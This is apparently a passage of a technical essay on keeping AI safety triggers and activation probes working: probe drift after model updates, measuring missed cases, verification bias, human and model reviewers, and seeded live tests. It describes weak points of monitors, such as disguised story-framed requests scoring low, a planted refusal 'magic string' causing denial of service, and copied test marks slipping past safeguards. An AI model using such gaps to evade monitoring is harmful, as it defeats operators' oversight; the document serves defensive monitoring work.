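Several studies from 2026 measure what happens when an operator updates a model but not its probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four tasks on two open models, then applied them unchanged to twelve altered versions. Duan measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

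Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, did little harm to the probes. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of tests, depending on the type of quantization. After fine-tuning (further training on new data), it fell that much in 43% to 54% of tests. Probes for personal data were affected most and probes for refusal least. New probes trained on the updated models recovered nearly all the lost performance, so the information was still in the hidden states but in a slightly different direction. Duan could also repair the old probes without labelled examples by fitting a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones.

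Duan also reports that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, harmfulness probes lost a median of ten percentage points of recall across all updates. But with about 150 harmless test prompts, a 1% rate is only one or two false positives. The figure also assumes a threshold reset for each model to give that rate, whereas a deployed trigger keeps its old threshold.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, also kept the threshold fixed. They set it to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then ran the same prompts through the new one. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, nearly all of which were between a base model and its chat version. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A second set of nine comparisons used different data and prompt formats, and covered updates to chat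 models and separate stages of their training. The rate at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one.

That last case is the dangerous one for anyone looking for triggers that have stopped firing. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the false-positive rate fell by about 95%, and recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but nearly all the scores had dropped relative to the threshold, much as in the example at the start of this section. An operator who checked only AUC after the update would have approved a trigger that had lost half its recall. AUC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons.

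*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) is only an apparent counterexample. It reports that probes from base models still work on their successors, but according to Shire and Kim, that result is based on AUC, and at a fixed threshold the transferred probes flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Shire and Kim also compared ways to detect the damage. The simplest good one works as follows:

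1. Keep the harmless prompts that set the threshold, along with their old scores.
2. After an update, score the same prompts again.
3. Take the mean and standard deviation of both sets of scores.
4. Treat each set as a normal distribution and calculate the share above the threshold.
5. Raise an alarm if the new share is at least twice the old one, or at most half of it.

In the first set of models, tested at many layers, the five-step check caught 92% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly passed 90% of the others. A rule based on AUC caught 2%. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the same scores caught more than the five-step check, but it raised false alarms on nearly half of the other cases because it reacts to any change in the distribution, including changes far from the threshold.

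Neither the check nor the repair needs new labels. Resetting the threshold to flag 1% of the stored prompts on the new model brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the first set. This should usually recover most of the lost recall too, since the ranking had barely changed. However, Shire and Kim used thresholds that flag one harmless prompt in a hundred. A trigger that flags one in a million depends on the extreme tail of the score distribution, where real scores may differ greatly from a normal curve, and a few thousand stored prompts are too few to show the tail's shape.

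### Drift without failure, and failure without drift

Scoring the same stored prompts every day also helps explain drift in live scores, which can happen while recall stays the same. A new customer may send thousands of tax forms, or a school holiday may begin. If live scores move and the scores of the stored prompts don't, the traffic has changed and the detector probably hasn't. If both move, the operator should look for a change in the model, the detector or the software that connects them. A change in traffic can still reduce recall, as the long prompts did with the Gemini probes, so steady scores on the stored prompts don't rule out a problem with the trigger.

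Recall can also fall to zero with no visible drift, which is worse. If one request in a million is a true case, a sample of 10,000 scores has a 99% chance of containing none. Comparing two whole days of a million requests each wouldn't reveal the loss either. If the day's one true case used to score 5 and now scores 1, because users have found a new way to phrase it, D changes by at most one millionth, while the critical value is about 0.002. The stored harmless prompts score exactly as before, and a control chart of firings would take years to show the loss. The missed request can't be distinguished by its score from the harmless requests that also score low.

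## Human review of traffic on which the trigger did not fire

If a missed case scores as low as a harmless request, someone has to read the request to recognise it. Reviewers usually start with the requests on which the trigger fired, because there are few of them and users may be complaining. Reading these gives the trigger's precision but not its recall, which also depends on the cases the trigger missed.

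### What reviewed alerts leave out

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's system for monitoring its employees' AI agents, which processes over 10,000 sessions a day with coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. One language model screens each session and closes those it classifies as clearly harmless. A second model investigates the rest, looking up the source code of the tools involved and the company's policies. Sessions that still look suspicious go to security analysts.

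The analysts judged 34% of these alerts to be real problems, most often exposed passwords or access keys. Another 17% were true but not malicious, mostly caused by Uber's own security testers, and 49% were false. Precision is therefore 34% for planning the analysts' workload, but 51% for judging whether the detector recognises attacks, since it should catch the testers too.

These figures don't measure how many attacks the two models let through. Li and colleagues measured recall only on a benchmark they built, with 42 attacks among 302 tasks. ADR caught 28 of the attacks, or 67%, including all nine in two categories but only one of the five that abused permissions, so its recall on live traffic depends on which attacks people attempt. The benchmark can't be used to estimate precision on live traffic either, because ADR raised no false alarms on it.

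Uber later added a filter that uses fixed text patterns to block credentials before they reach the agent. Of the 212 strings it flagged, 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. If employees had also pasted a thousand keys in a format the patterns don't cover, the precision would still be 97.2%.

Reading more of the fired cases wouldn't help bound the number of missed cases. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that selects some items for review and excludes the rest. Whatever the labels on the selected items, every excluded item could be a true case, and someone who sees only the selected items would have the same data either way. Their upper bound on missed cases is therefore valid only if it allows for the whole excluded pool.

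Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also show that to rule out m or more missed cases in a pool of N excluded items, any valid audit needs on the order of N/m labels, even if it chooses each item based on earlier labels. For a million requests on which the trigger didn't fire, ruling out ten or more missed cases with 95% confidence means reviewing a random sample of about 259,000 and finding no true cases. The proof assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and that the operator finalizes the filter before seeing the labels. Anyone who uses the missed cases to retrain the detector therefore needs a fresh sample to test the new version.

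### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, gives the example of prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's blood level of prostate-specific antigen is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer. Researchers often overlook the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

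Begg and Greenes published a simple correction in 1983. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, it takes the proportion of true cases among the patients whom doctors verified and applies it to those they did not. The calculation treats each test result separately. For a trigger, it might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Requests | Reviewed | True cases found | Estimated true cases |
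|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fired | 100 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Trigger did not fire | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 10 |

Among the reviewed requests alone, the trigger caught 40 of 41 true cases, a recall of 98%. The corrected estimate is 80 out of 90, or 89%. Without reviews in the second row, there would be no proportion to apply and therefore no corrected estimate.

The correction assumes that reviewers sampled at random within each row. It also depends heavily on the single missed case. If there are ten missed cases in total, a sample of 100,000 contains none of them 35% of the time, and the corrected recall is then 100%. If the sample contains two, the corrected recall is 80%. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* concludes that such corrections don't work well when there are few false negatives, which is normal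 for a trigger with a rare target.

### Sampling at random and by score

Few operators can review 100,000 requests a day. Suppose the reviewers have time for 1,000 a day, and the million requests a day on which the trigger didn't fire contain ten missed cases. A random sample of 1,000 would contain 0.01 missed cases on average, so the reviewers would see about one every 100 days.

The detector's scores can help. Suppose the 1,000 requests that scored just below the threshold contain five of the ten missed cases, and the operator divides the reviewers' time equally between these and all the others:

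| Group | Requests | Missed cases | Reviewed | Found on average | 95% upper bound if reviewers find none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, at random | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | about 3,000 |
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 5 | 500 | 2.5 | about 5 |
| All others | 999,000 | 5 | 500 | 0.0025 | about 6,000 |

The reviewers read half of the top group and find 2.5 missed cases on average, which weighting scales up to the correct total of five. In the other group they will almost certainly find nothing, and by the rule of three up to 6,000 missed cases could remain there. If the trigger caught 15 true cases that day, its recall could be anywhere from 0.25% to 75%, and the true figure is 60%. Score-based sampling finds near misses well, but it can't rule out missed cases that the detector confidently scored as harmless. It doubles the upper bound on those cases because it halves the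 number of reviews for the bulk of the traffic.

To combine samples taken at different rates, the operator divides each missed case by the probability that its request would be chosen for review:

M = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Here M is the inverse-probability estimate of the number of missed cases, the sum runs over the reviewed requests, yᵢ is 1 for a missed case and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the request's probability of selection. In the example, π is 0.5 in the top group, so each missed case found there counts as two. In the other group π is about 0.0005, so each counts as 1,998. On 399 days out of 400, the reviewers find nothing in the large group and the estimate averages five. On the remaining day it is about 2,000. The long-run average is ten, which is correct but of little use to an operator looking at yesterday's figure.

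If reviewers read 500 requests from the large group every day for a year and find no missed cases, the upper bound falls from 6,000 a day to about 16, as long as the detector and the traffic stay the same.

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses a smoother version of this design. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample in which an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with its risk score from the company's safety models. In three policy areas, violating items were 6 to 11 times as common in this sample as in one drawn by views alone. The estimator can't correct for items that had no chance of selection, so a small constant in the formula gives even items with a score of zero some chance, and items without a score get a typical one, such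 as the day's median. If the risk scores become less accurate, the estimate stays correct on average but its margin of error grows.

A tenfold gain wouldn't be enough for a very rare target, since reviewers would go from finding 0.01 missed cases a day to only 0.1, or one every ten days. The N/m limit also applies to score-based samples, because it doesn't depend on where the missed cases are. An operator can use fewer labels only by assuming that true cases tend to score higher, and that assumption is in doubt.

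### Reports, second detectors and account history

Missed cases with low scores are easier to find using a signal other than the score. User reports take the least effort to collect, but people who wanted a forbidden answer don't report getting one. Even on Pinterest, where other users also see the content, Dobi and colleagues found that the measured rate of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

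A second detector is more useful if it works differently from the trigger, for example a classifier that reads the text if the trigger uses a probe. Reviewers read the requests that only the second detector flagged. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. If the trigger caught 30 confirmed cases, the second detector caught 20, and 15 were caught by both, then the trigger caught three quarters of the second detector's cases. If it also caught three quarters of all cases, there were 30/0.75 = 40 in total. Together the detectors found 35, so both missed five.

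Ecologists estimate animal populations in this way, and *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related method to document searches. In simulations, the method's estimates of how many relevant documents remained were accurate enough for reviewers to know when to stop. But the simple calculation assumes that the detectors miss cases independently. If another 40 true cases were in a language that neither detector handles, the estimate would still be 40 when the correct number was 80.

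Account history can also point to missed cases. Someone who is refused four times in ten minutes and then gets an answer may have found a wording that works, so the fifth request is worth reading. An operator can put such requests in a separate group and review all of them, which makes π equal to 1. However, the result applies only to that group, which leaves out requests that succeeded on the first attempt. Privacy rules may also restrict who can read these conversations.

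### Elusion tests in lawsuits

Lawyers have the same problem when they search huge collections of emails for documents they must hand over to the other side. Their standard check is the elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the documents that the search didn't find or reviewers had rejected. The elusion rate is the share of documents in this sample that are relevant.

A 2023 order by Favro, a court-appointed special master, in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* shows how misleading a low rate can be. Deal Genius had produced 54 documents. It then sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 it had left out and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. At that rate, it had missed about 490 relevant documents, nine times as many as it had produced. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number could be anywhere from about 60 to 1,800. O2COOL proposed another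 search term, which found 28 more documents, all relevant, and Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further term.

Favro notes that the parties in a case may agree to stop searching if the elusion rate is below a benchmark such as 2%. Here, a rate just under 2% would have meant about 11,800 missed documents. He therefore suggests searching further, even if the rate is low, when the collection is large and relevant documents are rare.

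The sample size was close to what is customary in this field. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. That margin is too wide to be useful for a rate of 0.08%. More generally, according to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), vendors and commentators have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately samples can measure recall.

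An elusion test can also miss mistakes made by reviewers, because it samples only the documents they didn't read. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives a hypothetical case in which reviewers accept 250,000 documents and reject 750,000, while another 4 million go unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant, so recall appears to be 76%. But the reviewers had also rejected many relevant documents, and counting those lowers recall to around 40%. The same can happen when a second detector clears requests that the first one flagged, so the cleared requests need their own sample.

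### How social platforms measure what they miss

Social media companies have the most experience with sampling at the scale of a large AI service. Facebook (2021) reported a "proactive rate" of over 97% for hate speech, which is the share of the hate speech it removed that its systems found before users reported it. The company acknowledged that this rate doesn't show what its systems miss, and it prefers to measure prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of violating content.

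Meta, Facebook's parent company, estimates the prevalence of violations by having people label a sample of views, and it samples more heavily where violations are more likely. Reviewers find too few examples of very rare violations to estimate their prevalence, so Meta publishes only an upper limit for those. It doesn't sample private messages. Conversations with a language model are more like private messages than public posts, so an AI company may not be able to copy this method in full.

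YouTube does something similar. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* put the share of violating views at 0.16% to 0.18% in late 2020. Google then commissioned the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett to assess the method. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, explains that YouTube sorts videos into five groups by classifier score, sends thousands of sampled views to human reviewers each day, and adjusts the sample sizes to the violation rates of the previous 90 days. He illustrates this with a hypothetical day of 4,000 reviews:

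| Group | Share of views | Violating views | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 52.5% |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.50% | 20.7% |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1.0% | 14.6% |
| High risk | 1% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| No score available | 4% | 0.25% | 5.9% |

More than half of the reviews still go to the lowest-risk group because it contains a fifth of all violations. An operator who reviewed only near misses would never see those violations. The last group is also worth copying because it corresponds to eligible requests that the detector never evaluated.

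The design reduces the standard deviation of the daily estimate from about 0.071 percentage points, for a simple random sample, to 0.054. The gain is useful, but the method works mainly because violations are fairly common. At an overall rate of 0.2%, even a simple random sample of 4,000 views a day contains eight violations on average. If a trigger missed ten cases per million requests, reviewers checking a random sample of the same size would find one every 25 days on average.

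### Reviewers' mistakes

So far we have assumed that reviewers are always right. If they instead correctly recognise 99.9% of harmless requests, which would be very good, they will wrongly label about 100 of every 100,000 requests they read from the example as true cases. A sample of that size contains one real case, so an operator who treated every label as correct would estimate 1,010 missed cases a day instead of ten.

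Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction for this:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

where f is the share of harmless items that reviewers wrongly flag and r is the share of true cases they recognise. In the example the measured rate is 0.101% and f is 0.1%, so nearly all of the measured rate is error. If f were really 0.102%, the corrected rate would be negative. To measure f with a standard error of 0.001 percentage points, the operator would need about ten million harmless requests with known labels. It is much cheaper to have an expert read the 101 flagged requests again. Meta sometimes has two people label the same sample, with a third to settle disagreements, but a second reader may make the same mistake if the request is ambiguous.

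A change in how reviewers work can look like a change in traffic. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and the company attributes the apparent increase to better training and workflows for reviewers. Changing the definition of a violation can also change the measured rate. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, stricter rules on gambling content slightly raised YouTube's violation rate in 2025.

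A second reading can correct false labels, but not true cases that the first reviewer passed as harmless. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

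Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people didn't become reliably worse at telling them from other items, but they needed more evidence before answering "present". The shift was larger when they learned after each image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback nearly always confirmed that there was nothing to find. The true effect may be smaller than the published average, since the more precise studies found smaller shifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute missed targets mainly to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

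It is uncertain how well this applies to people who read requests to a language model. In most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images, making them thousands of times more common than a typical missed case. Reading a request is also more like sorting items into categories than searching a picture, and rarity can have the opposite effect on sorting. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which people who sorted items without feedback began to count borderline items as members of a category as clear examples became rare. Reviewers might therefore miss more true cases, flag more harmless requests, or both.

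An operator can estimate how many true cases reviewers miss by mixing known ones into the review queue. If reviewers miss 30%, the upper bound of 6,000 in the earlier example rises to about 8,600. Making reviewers more alert is harder. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only one that helped was giving searchers short bursts in which targets were frequent and they received feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

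### Language models as first reviewers

A language model can read far more requests than people can. Suppose one reads all million requests in the example, correctly flags nine of the ten missed cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless requests. People would then check about 1,009 requests a day and find nine missed cases. If they checked the same number of randomly chosen requests, they would find about one missed case every 100 days. The second model in Uber's system cost $0.029 per task on the benchmark, and at that price reading all the requests would cost $29,000 a day. Most chat requests are shorter than those tasks, so they would probably cost less.

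Pinterest already works at this scale, using a language model to label over a million items a day at about 5% of the cost of human labels. On test sets labelled by specialists, the model's F1 score was within about 0.5% of the human reviewers' and its accuracy within about 3.2%. That is good enough for Pinterest's purposes, but it doesn't show that the model would wrongly flag only one harmless request in a thousand. If it flagged 1% of a million requests a day, people would have 10,000 to check daily.

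The first model can also permanently discard true cases. When Li and colleagues removed the screening model from Uber's system and sent every benchmark task to the second model, recall rose from 67% to about 80%, with two false alarms and 29% higher costs. The screening model was supposed to pass on anything doubtful, but it had evidently dismissed some attacks that the second model would have detected.

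A more serious problem arises if the reviewing model misses the same cases as the detector. Dobi and colleagues argue that their labels are independent of Pinterest's enforcement models, which only influence the choice of sample. But separate models can have the same weaknesses, and Dobi and colleagues don't report how often the labeling and enforcement models get the same item wrong. Meta is deploying more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules, and it also plans to use AI tools to measure prevalence. If both miss the same violations, measured prevalence could fall while users see as many violations as before.

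Checking the reviewing model against people doesn't necessarily reveal this, because the cases a detector misses aren't typical. The Gemini probes, for example, missed far more attacks disguised as stories than plain ones. Suppose a reviewing model recognises 90% of plain true cases but only 20% of disguised ones, and all ten of the day's missed cases are disguised. It will find two of them, and an operator who tested it on plain cases will correct for a recall of 90% and estimate 2.2 missed cases instead of ten. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, but with a target this rare, that part would almost never include a missed case. The test set therefore needs disguised cases from people who try to get past the safeguards, since a set built from what the detector has already caught contains few of them.

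## Controlled tests: sending known cases through the live path

When true cases are so rare that even a large sample contains none, the operator can run a seeded test. The operator sends a known true case into the service by the same route as users' requests and checks that the trigger fires.

### How a seeded test works

1. Someone writes a request that the trigger should catch and records the expected score, action and log entry.
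2. A program sends the request through the public entry point, using the same software as customers do.
3. The program checks the response, which should be a refusal or name the fallback model.
4. It finds the request in the log and checks that the row contains a score, a threshold and the action carried out.
5. If anything is missing, it alerts an engineer and reports the first step that failed.

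*Monitoring Distributed Systems*, Google's 2016 guide to how its engineers monitor their services, would class these tests as black-box monitoring, which tests what a user would see. It says that only end-to-end tests can detect a service that returns the wrong content with a success code. A harmful answer returned in place of a refusal is a fault of this kind.

Many engineers test only the detector by running stored examples through it, which measures the scores but skips the entry point, the action and the log. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists faults that such a test would miss. A retry handler may resend a request without the fallback setting. The setting doesn't carry over to model calls made from inside a tool. A shared flag can get out of sync and leave requests unprotected. Each route therefore needs its own known test case and its own expected result.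 In Anthropic's batch service, for example, a refused request comes back marked as succeeded, and automatic fallback isn't available.

Sending an identical seed every ten minutes might also fail to test the classifier, because Anthropic's API keeps a conversation on the fallback model for about an hour and recognises it by a hash of its content. An operator could detect this from the `usage.iterations` field, which would have no entry for the original model.

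If the trigger is broken, the model will answer the seed. For dangerous subjects, the program should discard the answer after checking it, and the operator should choose seeds whose answers would do little harm if they leaked.

### Keeping test traffic out of the counts

If a precise trigger fires once in 100 days on real traffic, hourly seeds would produce 2,400 test firings for every real one. The operator therefore has to be able to remove test firings from the firing rate. They also don't belong in drift statistics or training data. Otherwise, tests can distort the records, as happened when Wu's observer ran tests that added invented failures to its own score history for two months.

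The safest way to mark test requests is to keep a list of their identifiers where the detector and the routing software can't read it. The reporting code matches the list to the log afterwards. If the mark travels with the request, for instance as a "test" header, some software may handle the request differently, and the test would no longer follow the same path as users' requests.

Seeds should come from a dedicated account. Where a company checks whole accounts, as OpenAI does in many cases, an account that sends a forbidden request every hour would soon lose access. The operator can exempt the test account from suspension but must still apply the trigger to it.

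Testing a supplier's trigger can cost the customer money too. Anthropic bills for refused requests about biology, competing AI models and the extraction of hidden reasoning, even if the refusal comes before any output. Refused requests in every category also count against the customer's rate limits.

### Test strings and what they prove

Some suppliers offer a harmless string that triggers a safeguard. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a string that made the API return a refusal when sent as a prompt. They could use it to check that refusals reached their software and that their code recognised and handled them, without writing a forbidden request. The test didn't show whether a classifier would recognise a real forbidden request, such as one for help with a cyberattack.

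Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that an attacker could also exploit the string by hiding it in a document, a support ticket or a log file that Claude would later read. Claude would then refuse every request for as long as the string remained in the conversation history. Frichette reports that the string no longer worked as of May 2026, and Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, a copy of the documentation from that month, doesn't mention it. Anyone who still ran a daily test with the string would have received an ordinary answer and might have concluded that the trigger was dead, when the test string may just have been obsolete.

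Antivirus software has had a public test file since the early 1990s. The EICAR file, named after the research institute that published it, is a harmless program of 68 printable characters that most antivirus products treat as a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with real viruses to setting fire to the office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works.

Detecting the EICAR test file proves very little about a scanner's ability to detect viruses. Abrams (1999) points out in *Giving the EICAR Test File Some Teeth* that a scanner with four-year-old signatures would pass the test but probably miss every macro virus in existence. At least one product kept the EICAR signature in a separate file, so it could pass even if all its other signature files were missing. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from AMTSO, the industry's testing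 standards body, accepts the file only as a check that the program is installed and "awake".

But Abrams, who worked at Microsoft, learned much more from the file by varying how he packaged it. He saved it under different file extensions, compressed it in different formats and embedded it in Office documents. One scanner skipped any directory whose name had an extension but no prefix. Another product sent its virus alert to the wrong administrator. Abrams notes that a scheduled scan may report no infected files either because there were none or because it skipped some of its targets, and that a set of test files shows which. An operator can test a language model in the same way by putting one seed in a typed message, an attached file, a web page and a tool's output.

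Test files can also give attackers a way past the safeguard. The worm Bat/Bwg.a@MM began with the EICAR string, and according to AMTSO, many products at first mistook it for the harmless test file. In 2003 EICAR tightened the file's definition so that only a few blank characters may follow the string. An AI company that lets marked test requests through without acting on them runs the same risk, because an attacker may learn to copy the mark.

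### How often to test

A safety valve in a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system may have to close only once in ten years, and nobody can tell from normal operation whether it would. The international standard IEC 61508 therefore relies on proof tests, in which someone deliberately triggers the safety function.

Suppose faults occur at random at a constant rate λ. (This λ is a failure rate, not the expected number of firings for which the letter stood earlier.) If the function worked at its last test, the probability that it has broken by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when λt is small. This rises from zero just after a test to λT just before the next one, where T is the interval between tests. The average share of time spent broken is therefore

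λT/2

For longer intervals the exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT). Here are the results for a trigger that breaks once in two years on average, so that λ = 0.5 per year:

| Time between tests | λT/2 | Exact average | Days broken per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.25 |
| One week | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.8 |
| One month | 2.1% | 2.1% | 7.5 |
| Three months | 6.3% | 6.0% | 22 |
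| One year | 25% | 21% | 78 |

An operator can also calculate T from a target. To keep the trigger broken for no more than 1% of the time, T must be at most 2 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.04 years, or about 15 days. *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, by the safety consultancy Risknowlogy, quotes IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industry that requires plants to set their test frequency with this kind of calculation.

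The formula doesn't include repair time. If an engineer takes two days to fix each fault, that adds about 0.3% in this example, four times the share that remains with daily testing. Testing more than once a day would then help little unless repairs also became faster.

It also applies only to functions that are rarely needed. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, limits it to at most one demand a year and says tests should be much more frequent than demands, so that a test reveals the fault before a real emergency occurs. A trigger with one true case a day exceeds the yearly limit. With monthly tests, a complete fault would go unnoticed for about 15 days on average, and the trigger would miss about 15 cases. With hourly tests, it would miss an average of one case per 48 faults.

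The failure rate is hard to know. The hospital alerts that Kassakian and colleagues studied broke at a rate of about 0.6% a year, and at that rate even yearly testing would leave an alert broken only 0.3% of the time. Software usually breaks because somebody changed something, not because it wears out like a valve, so an operator should run the seeds after every model update and configuration change as well as on a fixed schedule.

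### Tests that cover only part of the chain

HSE gives the example of a valve that can fail in four ways, at a combined rate of 0.016 failures a year. If the plant tests the valve fully every four years, it is unavailable 3.2% of the time on average. A partial test, which moves the valve a little without closing it, can find the faults that account for 0.009 of those 0.016 failures a year. Adding a partial test every three months reduces the unavailable time to 1.5%. Even constant partial testing couldn't reduce it below 1.4%, because the remaining faults can still go undetected for up to four years, until the next full test.

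A test string is a partial test of this kind. Suppose half the faults of the trigger in the table above affect the detector and the other half affect the action and the log. If the operator uses a string to test only the action and the log every minute, and sends a real seed once a year, the trigger will still be broken about 12% of the time. Sending the real seed every month, with no string, would reduce this to 2%.

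### What seeds show about recall

If a trigger catches all 50 seeds, the lower 95% bound on its recall is about 94%, from the rule of three applied to misses (1 − 3/50). With only a few seeds, the exact formula for catching all n of them, 0.05^(1/n), is more accurate.

| Seeds sent | Seeds caught | Lower 95% bound on recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 50 | 94% |
| 50 | 45 | 80% |
| 300 | 300 | 99% |

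The bound holds only for cases that resemble the seeds. One of the Gemini probes would have done well on short seeds while missing most long attacks, and Wu's rules caught every known pattern but no new one. If the seeds resemble 80% of the true cases on a service, a bound of 94% guarantees an overall recall of only 75%. In practice, nobody knows what share of the true cases the seeds resemble.

The seeds also have to be independent. If the fifty are ten rewordings of each of five requests, and the trigger treats all rewordings of a request alike, the bound is only 55%. Sending the same seeds again tomorrow can show that nothing has broken since today, but it doesn't improve the bound.

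An operator therefore needs a small fixed set of cases, sent often to check that the trigger still fires, and a larger set for estimating recall. The larger set must be renewed regularly with cases the detector's developers haven't seen, because they might train the detector on cases they have seen.

The fixed set should include seeds that score just above the threshold. In the earlier example, the trigger fired above 4 and a model update lowered every score by 0.5. A blatant seed with a score of 9 would still set off the trigger after the update, but one with a score of 4.3 would not. If the scores are recorded, the blatant seed is useful too, because a drop from 9 to 8.5 on an identical request is easy to see.

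### Fictitious bombs in airport baggage

Airports have run seeded tests on live traffic for decades, though they test people. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe the procedure at a European airport:

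1. The system adds a fictitious item to 2.9% of the bags. Other airports use between 1% and 4%.
2. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
3. The system immediately reveals whether the item was fictitious.
4. If it was, the screener inspects the same image again without it, since the bag might also contain a real threat. If it wasn't, staff search the bag.
5. The system records a hit or a miss for every fictitious item.

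The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. The seeds also help the screeners, because they make targets less rare and provide feedback.

Screeners detect most of the items. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one airport and cites earlier studies with rates of about 80% to 90%. A continuous stream of seeds can also show when detection gets worse. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, cites a study in which hit rates began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high.

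Buser and colleagues found that screeners who did better on the fictitious items were also more likely to detect real ones in covert tests, in which people try to smuggle prohibited items through security. Their data included about 1.2 million projected images, shown to 728 screeners over four years, and nearly 1,200 covert tests. It had long been unclear whether these figures predicted detection of real threats. An earlier comparison with covert tests, based on much less data, had found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

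A screener's score becomes reasonably reliable (0.7, where 1 would mean no random error) after about 100 projected images. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for decisions that affect a person's job, which takes about 170 images by their formula. The images also have to be difficult enough that screeners detect no more than 90% of them on average. Otherwise, the scores differ too little to distinguish good screeners from bad ones.

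The main weakness is that many images look wrong. In the 2022 study, 51 screeners rated 600 projected images, and 34% had visible artifacts or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners may learn to look for the artifacts instead of the weapons, which would raise the hit rate without improving security. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, an earlier study, recommends a large image library that is representative of the items screeners have to find.

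Feedback and more frequent targets would help only human reviewers, because an automatic detector doesn't become less attentive when nothing happens. Unrealistic seeds are a problem for both. If a language model writes all the seeds, they may share a style that real attackers don't use, and a detector trained on similar text may respond to that style. A covert test for a language model would mean paying outsiders to attempt the misuse in their own words, through ordinary accounts, and comparing the trigger's recall on their requests with its recall on the seeds.

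### Should a working trigger that never fires stay?

Engineers from different traditions would disagree about what to do with a trigger that passes its seeded tests every month but has never fired on a real request.

Google says that alerting configuration that is rarely exercised, which for some of its teams means less than once a quarter, "should be up for removal", because monitoring systems grow until they become fragile, hard to change and expensive to maintain. Each alert also has to be worth the interruption, since engineers who receive too many begin to ignore them, including the real ones. The advice is ten years old, and Google has since rewritten the book it comes from, but it matches a common experience in software that old rules nobody understands make every change riskier.

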